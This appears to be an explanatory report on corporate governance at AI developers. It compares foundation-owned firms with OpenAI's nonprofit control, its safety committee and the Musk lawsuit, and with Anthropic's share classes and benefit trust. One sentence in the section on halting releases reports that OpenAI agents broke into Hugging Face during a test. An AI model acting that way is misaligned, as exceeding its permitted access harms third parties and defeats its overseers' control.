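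In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation moved quickly to change Novo Nordisk's board. The company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in obesity drugs, and its shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024. The board wanted to add some new members while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted broader change. When they could not agree, the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016. He then chaired both the foundation and the company.

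The other shareholders could not have prevented this, although many of them presumably also wanted the company to recover. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation's interests are close to those of investors. Under its charter, the foundation is meant to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to support research and humanitarian work, and it needs Novo Nordisk's dividends to pay for much of that work.

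Hershey, the American chocolate company, is similar. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes and uses its income to support a school for children from poor families. The trustees would fail the children if they chose directors who neglected profit. The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish companies like this, which a nonprofit controls for their income, from those a nonprofit controls to change how they behave.

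Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, avoids the conflict because it has no outside investors. In 2022 the founding family gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and all the non-voting shares to a nonprofit that works on environmental causes. The family still helps guide both. If the trust gives up profit to reduce pollution, the nonprofit has less to spend, but no investor loses money. An AI developer could hardly copy this unless it found a way to pay for its computing power without outside investors.

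Suppose delaying a model costs a developer $10 billion. A foundation with 28% of the equity would lose $2.8 billion that it could have spent on its own causes, and the other shareholders would lose $7.2 billion, so both would have a reason to oppose the delay. A trust with no equity and a duty to prevent harm would lose nothing, and might be obliged to insist on the delay. Fried and Reiter conclude that the success of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in an AI developer controlled by such a trust. It should not reassure the public either, because neither company's owner has a purpose that regularly requires it to give up profit.

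### Research on foundation-owned companies

The economist Steen Thomsen and his co-authors have found little sign that foundations run companies badly in Denmark, even though nobody can dismiss a foundation as owner and it has no personal stake in profit. In a 1996 study of the largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others and relied less on debt.

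Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn also viewed foundations as patient owners in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. An often-quoted estimate from this research is that about 60% of them last 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

Some of that gap in survival probably arises because founders tend to donate businesses that are already successful, and because a foundation whose charter forbids a sale will turn down takeovers that would end another company's separate existence. Low debt helps a company through bad years, but it can also mean that the company passes up risky investments that would have paid off.

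Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations with one another, using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", meaning how separate a foundation's board is from the managers of the company it owns. Companies with more distance performed better on average. One explanation is that a separate board judges managers more impartially, but a foundation may also keep more distance when its company is doing well. Sørensen's two chairmanships at Novo Nordisk reduced this distance when the foundation thought the company needed closer attention.

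The Danish results are good evidence that a company can do well without an owner who gets rich from it. They provide little evidence about whether a foundation would hold back a dangerous model, because the studies measure profit, debt and survival, and most of the foundations want their companies to grow. Many of the companies also grew slowly, using their own earnings. A foundation that wants to keep control of an AI developer while raising tens of billions of dollars must either sell shares with few votes or accept investors who will want a say.

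### Who constrains the trustees?

A public supervisor can restrain trustees, but may have aims of its own. In July 2002 Hershey's trustees decided to sell the company so that the school their trust funds would not depend on a single business. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community and won a temporary order against the sale. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the price fell to $65. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust.

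Klick and Sitkoff count this as a failure of supervision, since the children at the school were the trust's main beneficiaries. Hershey residents who feared for their jobs may have seen it differently. The case also qualifies the claim that Hershey has no sharp conflict. The trustees and the investors both stood to gain from a sale, and the conflict was with a public official who put the community first.

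Another option is to let investors dismiss the guardians, as a large enough majority can at Anthropic. Fried and Reiter think this makes a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely, but they accept that guardians who fear dismissal may do too little. Investors are also an odd choice to supervise the guardians if the guardians' purpose is to protect people outside the company.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving the public a more direct role through a perpetual purpose trust. The trust would hold a golden share that could outvote all the other shares combined. A committee would govern the trust, and its members would be either a representative sample of the public, chosen by lottery, or people elected by those with a stake in the company's decisions. Neither the founder nor the sitting members would choose who serves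 on the committee.

The proposal takes up one sentence of a long paper about sharing AI models, so it leaves most of the design unspecified. A committee small enough to act quickly may not represent the public well. If a fifth of the public holds some view, a random group of 12 has about a 7% chance of including nobody who holds it. Organisers can reduce this problem by balancing the group for age, income and region, but somebody must choose those categories and decide whether to draw members from one country or from everywhere the models are used.

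Members chosen by lottery would also need time and independent experts to understand a safety report, or they would depend on the company's account of it. Seger and colleagues offer a milder version, in which the randomly chosen group elects directors from a list of nominees. This would put more experienced people on the board but give power to whoever draws up the list.

No leading AI developer has adopted either version. Unlike Ben & Jerry's directors, a citizens' committee would at least start with enough votes to replace the company's management. It would still need money that the company could not cut off, a clear right to sue, and membership rules that management could not change.

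## OpenAI's nonprofit owner

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Early in 2017 its leaders realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. By that summer they and Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, had agreed that the next step was to create a for-profit company, but they had not agreed on who would control it. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it, he demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and to be chief executive.

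On 20 September 2017 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He called the talks "the highest stakes conversation that Greg and I have ever participated in", according to the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The founders' goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Sutskever warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he did not want that, but Sutskever and Brockman replied that his conduct in the talks suggested otherwise. Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* quotes their view that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

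Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would be temporary, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company*. Without a sunset clause, he could have changed his mind and kept control.

The parties to the lawsuit chose which emails to publish, but the founders wrote them years before anyone sued. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, in the same email, Sutskever and Brockman also said they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They rejected Musk's terms, and Altman became chief executive under a nonprofit board that could dismiss him.

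### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI later raised money through for-profit subsidiaries that the nonprofit controlled. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and that OpenAI's website advised them to invest "in the spirit of a donation". A nonprofit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so Microsoft could not vote them out even after it invested $10 billion in early 2023.

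On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

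Nobody disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but the board also needed employees to run the company afterwards, and they did not accept the decision. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up colleagues, computing power and a project. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees meant that they could keep much of this if they moved together. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, so the new team might have carried on with much of the same work. Some of the employees who signed the letter threatening to leave may have been bluffing, since leaving would have put their OpenAI equity at risk, but the board gave way before the threat was tested.

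The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because of their safety mission. Both could be right, because a board has to be able to trust what its chief executive tells it in order to supervise safety.

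The staff and Microsoft put roughly the same pressure on OpenAI's board that investors had put on Adam Neumann at WeWork. Such pressure can therefore remove a reckless founder or protect a popular one. It might be weaker against a narrower decision, because staff who would leave if the board fired a chief executive they admired might accept a month's delay to one model, particularly if the board gave its reasons.

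### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for causes such as health and education. OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, when the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

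The foundation received 26% of the company's equity, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. By the end of 2025, the equity was worth $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*.

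The foundation controls the company through a class of stock separate from this equity, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and lets it remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. She presents this as a risk to investors. Such a sale might be better for the public, because a foundation with no shares or warrant would lose nothing if a delay cut the company's value.

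Other shareholders' one power over the board is that they, too, can remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, notes that this takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders. If each ordinary share has one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. If the foundation's stake fell to 10%, the figure would be 74%. Other shareholders could remove a director they thought too cautious, but they can remove at most a third of the directors in any 12 months, and the foundation chooses the replacements.

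### The power to halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation only have to balance the two, so on paper this is among the strongest safety rules at any developer.

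Stokel-Walker describes an internal group that assesses each model's risks and advises Altman or someone he designates, who decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee does not normally make this first decision, so it has to notice a problem and step in. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that part-time directors can do this at a company with thousands of employees unless they have their own full-time staff and outside experts.

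The committee's explicit veto also applies to releases. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a veto over their release would have come too late. The committee oversees safety practices during development too, and could presumably have demanded a more secure test environment. But a private resolution from September 2024 sets out its detailed powers, so outsiders cannot tell how far they extend to training and testing.

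### Two boards with mostly the same people

When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. A director who sits on both must supervise the company for the foundation while helping to run it for its shareholders. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the final structure protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, but says of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

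If most of the foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint the company's board does little to restrain its managers and protects them from outside shareholders. Altman would then have much of the security that Musk gets from his votes at SpaceX, without owning any shares. Unlike Musk, he would depend on the directors' continued support, which he has lost once before.

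In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition that, within a year, at least two directors sit only on the foundation's board. California's version refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025 or anyone serving on it by the deadline.

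### Who can enforce the conditions

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. California's commitments are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's and explains that the state's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

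| Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors | The foundation, and the attorneys general if it misuses or neglects the power |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The foundation, through a contract with the company, and the attorneys general if the committee neglects its duties |
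| At least two directors sit only on the foundation's board | Both attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of the foundation's appointment right | California's attorney general |
| Public reports at least once a year | Both attorneys general |

If the company ignored the safety committee, the foundation could sue under its contract, but most of the people deciding whether to sue might also be directors of the company. The attorneys general do not have this conflict. Either could act if the foundation's directors let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would first need to know about it. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior company managers must be available four times a year, so a model could go from its first safety test to its release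 between meetings.

The foundation's directors can decide to give up its Class N stock. The foundation must notify California 21 days before agreeing to any charter change that would remove its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but not the power to veto the change. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without California's consent, and any dispute about it goes to the San Francisco Superior Court.

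OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This promise is harder to enforce. The attorneys general made the company adopt the charter, but Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

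Neither attorney general is publicly known to have gone to court over a condition. Bracy, whose coalition campaigned against the restructuring, reported in July 2026 that California had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI, but did not say what it concerned. The clearest success for both officials came before the restructuring, when OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. They had unusual leverage then, since OpenAI wanted them not to object, partly because SoftBank's full investment depended on the restructuring. They are unlikely to have as much leverage over the release of a particular model.

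Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is at least evidence that it tried, which weakens his claim, but the attempt's failure supports his conclusion.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

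The time limit for suing was three years, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Fortune (2026)). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also left open whether Microsoft had helped in any breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune (2026)).

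The verdict shows how hard it is for an outsider to enforce a charity's purpose. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue over its directors' duties. As a co-founder and donor, Musk had a better claim than most people to be heard, and he could afford any lawyer he wanted, but he lost because he sued too late. The verdict therefore does not vindicate the restructuring.

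Gradual change makes a lawsuit especially hard to time. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, first with capped-profit subsidiaries, then with billions of dollars from Microsoft, and finally with a public benefit corporation. Someone who sued at the first step would have had little evidence of harm, since the nonprofit still controlled everything, but waiting for better evidence might have meant missing the time limit. A new breach could start a new time limit, but most members of the public would still have no right to sue.

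### Plans for a listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that reports had pointed to 2027 for months and had given other reasons. In June, Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The safety explanation may be sincere, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI gave anything up for safety.

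Money may also affect the date of a listing. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A listing would bring in new capital and force OpenAI to publish far more about how its two boards work. It would also let public investors vote on removing directors and put managers under pressure from a daily share price. Altman has said that the mission will come first and that if the price falls, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*).

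OpenAI has announced no special votes for Altman, who has no equity in the company. Its filing is confidential, so its planned share classes are not public. Musk gained votes at SpaceX through grants of high-vote shares, but Altman could not easily do the same because OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to create or issue shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for an existing share class. If creating or issuing the shares also took away the foundation's sole right to appoint directors, California would have to receive 21 days' notice.

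### Too little or too much

The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a public company gradually drops its social commitments because a bidder who plans to abandon those commitments can offer shareholders more money. Each shareholder has too few votes to feel responsible for the result, so even those who care about the harm may sell. Because of this threat, managers who want to keep their jobs abandon the commitments before a bidder appears.

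*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power but gave equity to staff and to suppliers such as Microsoft, whom they could not do without. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and expects them to push both companies towards profit despite the limits on shareholders. Its best evidence is the events of November 2023. The staff's letter does not prove that they acted for money, since they may also have admired Altman or thought the board incompetent, but the board would have lost whatever their motive.

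Fried and Reiter draw the opposite warning from the same events. They say the directors risked wiping out OpenAI's investors and set back their own mission, the same "double trouble" they see at Ben & Jerry's. All but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found potential competitors. The harm to investors was mostly a risk that never materialised, since OpenAI was worth about $500 billion two years later. The claim that the mission was harmed is more convincing, although some of those researchers might have left anyway.

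The two arguments are compatible. A board that overreaches and loses may be succeeded by directors who attempt too little, and after 2023 OpenAI replaced safety-focused directors mostly with prominent people from government and technology. But drift is not inevitable. The attorneys general, who had no shares to protect, reversed part of it in 2025.

There is no public example of the safety committee halting a release. It may have changed plans in private, but outsiders would struggle to find out, and the October 2026 dismissals of three safety staff may make employees less willing to tell them. Even a well-judged decision to halt a release would bind only OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter expect developers without similar oversight to rush to take any profitable opportunity it gives up.

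## Anthropic's founders and its trust

OpenAI's nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic divides that power. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, a company owned by seven Anthropic co-founders has had the votes to fill three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four.

### Five classes of shares

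| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
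| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, apart from the trust's four seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

The founders also have Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4% of the company and the seven together own about 10%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Those stakes and the fund's shares are non-voting, so at least 33% of the stock has no vote. The founders' own shares therefore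 carry around 15% of the Class A votes, which brings their total to roughly 57% of the general vote.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. They would then together own about 2% of the company but still control half the general vote. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity would be nearly 50 percentage points, compared with 36 for Musk at SpaceX. At the offer price of $83, each founder would still have shares worth about $4 billion.

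Class E is the most unusual part of the design. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus mentions only "certain limited matters". The most important appears to be overruling the trust, which Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees do together.

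Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long safety delay that cut revenue might therefore also have cost Anthropic funding from Google. That risk has mattered less since the listing, when Google bought $10 billion of shares and the financing still available from it fell to $10 billion. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

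### When the founders disagree

The founders' company has seven members: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, Daniela Amodei; and Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, is not a member, but Anthropic told The Next Web that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

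A majority of the founders who remain in the company decides how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour of a merger, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes. In a deadlock, the other shareholders therefore decide, although the founders still have their own Class A votes.

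This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences privately. Seven members cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but once one founder leaves, the remaining six can split three to three.

The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining at the company. Five founders would have to leave, and there is no time limit, so the share could last for decades. As founders leave, the number needed to control the share falls from four to two. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, and if they were among the last three founders, they could together control half of the general vote.

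The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. After Class F ended, Class A holders would elect three directors and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

### Replacing Amodei or selling the company

Only the board can replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The four directors elected by the trust could dismiss him if they all agreed, even over the objections of the three directors elected with the founders' votes. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, but they can remove the directors they elected and replace them with others who are willing to dismiss him.

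Anthropic's founders are much more constrained over removal than Musk, because only his own votes can remove him at SpaceX. But the trust's majority is narrow. According to Zinner, one of its four seats needs an additional approval. A single vacancy or dissenting director would leave the trust with three votes out of seven. Under the charter in force just before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but the motion would fail without a tie-breaking vote.

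Under Delaware law, a sale of the whole company normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. Either the trust's directors or the founders can refuse. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half of the general vote.

The directors also have more freedom to refuse a buyer than they would at an ordinary company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the buyer's likely conduct against the price.

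Amending the charter also requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The founders can approve most amendments on the shareholders' behalf, but if all seven directors vote, they need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors. The trust's directors cannot pass an amendment without the founders unless the founders are deadlocked.

| Decision | The trust | The founders | Other shareholders |
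|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the chief executive | Its directors can do this if all four agree | Cannot do it or prevent it alone | No vote |
| Sell the company | Its directors can refuse | Can refuse | Decisive only if the founders deadlock |
| Amend the charter on ordinary matters | Its directors can refuse | Can refuse | Decisive only if the founders deadlock |
| End the trust's powers | Can be overruled | Can do it with the employees | Almost certainly cannot do it alone |

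None of these rules gives the trust a say over a particular model. Popular AI points out that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors to halt one. Four determined directors could order a delay or cancel a training run without a special veto.

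Before the listing, the trust had a right to advance notice of some decisions. These included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Such notice would at least give the trust's directors time to object before someone else had the model.

### How the trust chooses its members

Anthropic first wrote the idea into its investment documents in 2021, calling it the Long-Term Benefit Committee. It revised the legal structure over the next two years, and in 2023 created Class T stock and gave it to a Delaware purpose trust.

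Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. The trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit.

Anthropic keeps some influence over the appointment of trustees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped to design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new members. The final prospectus requires advance notice to the board's nominating committee. The founders can therefore argue against a candidate, but neither source describes a power to veto one.

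The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the burden of meeting the request would clearly outweigh the benefit. A request for safety test results should normally meet these terms, though Anthropic would be the first to judge what to withhold.

The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

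Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. That seems true of the current members, none of whom is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be well suited to judging whether a chief executive is honest or a government contract is unwise. But they would need expert help to assess a disputed test of a model's behaviour, and Anthropic's staff would be the most convenient source.

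### Eighteen months to use a majority

The trust was slow to use its appointment rights. Under the 2023 plan, it would elect one of five directors that September, and later a second and third. It would gain the right to elect a majority in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Planned date for the trust's first director |
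| May 2024 | Anthropic announces the trust's first director, Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | The trust gains the right to a second of five seats |
| November 2024 | The trust gains the right to a third seat, and so a majority |
| February 2026 | The trust has the right to four of seven seats |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan becomes the fourth trust-appointed director |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares |

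*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that the first appointment was about eight months late. It also reports that by the summer of 2024 the trust had failed to replace Matheny, who left in December 2023, and Christiano, who left in April 2024.

The funding milestone gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board from November 2024, but the trust did not fully use it until almost a year and a half later, when Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board and its appointees became a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust elects a majority as promised. Anthropic had promised a majority within four years of 2023, so it met that deadline early.

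The trust's majority lasted about a month. After Kreps resigned in May, the trust had three directors on a board of six. The other three were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. The trust had not filled the vacant seat by 7 October, when loops urged it to. During those months, the chief executive's tie-breaking vote could have decided any ordinary question on which the trust's directors disagreed with the other three.

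The listing also changed who fills the three seats outside the trust's control. In 2023 Anthropic created one seat for investors so that the board would represent their views directly "into the future". The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders can choose all three directors.

### The investor override

Anthropic announced in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company wanted a structure that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but it also considered the trust an experiment that might not work on the first attempt. It therefore planned to raise the required majority as it gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

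Anthropic did not publish the figures. AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and found that it gives shareholders two ways to approve changes to the trust's rights.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By separate groups | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the earliest preferred shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
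| By all voting shares together | 75% | 85% |

A change to the charter's sections on the trust also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, which meant four on a board of five. While the trust had elected only one director, the other four could have met this requirement without him, so the trust's slow appointments left it with less protection. A board of seven would need six directors to approve a change, including at least three of the trust's four.

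Amending the charter may not have been the only way to change the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the main related contracts all used the same amendment process. But loops, who read the charter as amended in September 2026, found no clause that let other shareholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. loops presumed the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

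In May 2026, Fried and Reiter praised Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust's power (Fortune, 2026). They saw this override as protection against guardians who did too much. The founders' share was not yet public when they wrote.

If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, the override has survived in some form, but it now depends mainly on the founders. Suppose the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote. All Class A shares together would supply only 49.9% of the vote, so outside investors would fall far short without the founders. The founders would have 50.1% from Class F and would need about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. If the founders can act with the employees instead, they may not need outside investors.

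Outside investors could probably use the override on their own only if the rules counted their shares separately from Class F. A deadlock among the founders might also restore the investors' influence, if the rule about copying the Class A vote applied to this decision. Either way, the investors would still have to assemble a very large majority among shareholders who mostly do not know one another.

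The founders' large financial stakes give them some of the same reasons as other investors to stop the trust from damaging the company. So there may still be a check on the overreaching trustees who worry Fried and Reiter, but investors can no longer provide it on their own. For anyone more worried about overreaching founders, the change is a serious weakness, because the founders can help remove the powers of the trust that is supposed to supervise them.

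Employees might prevent this by withholding their consent. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they could refuse to support founders who had abandoned it. But they also own shares, and the founders decide whom the company hires. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side. If Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could ask employees for a formal vote, so employees could support him without threatening to resign.

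The trust would have the advantage of speed in such a fight, because its directors could dismiss him at a single meeting, while a vote to overrule the trust would probably take longer. The directors would still need enough staff to accept the decision, as OpenAI's directors discovered.

### Why Anthropic wanted both

Anthropic's original argument for the trust starts from harm to people who have no contract with the company. Customers can negotiate for a lower price or better terms, but members of the public who might be harmed by a dangerous model have no bargaining power. Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors towards profit, so Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone besides shareholders too.

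Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. It said the trust could, for example, ensure that managers had incentives to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by governments, instead of trying above all to be first to market.

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. The founders' share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. The founders therefore did not simply impose it, but shareholders who wanted a listing had a good reason to agree.

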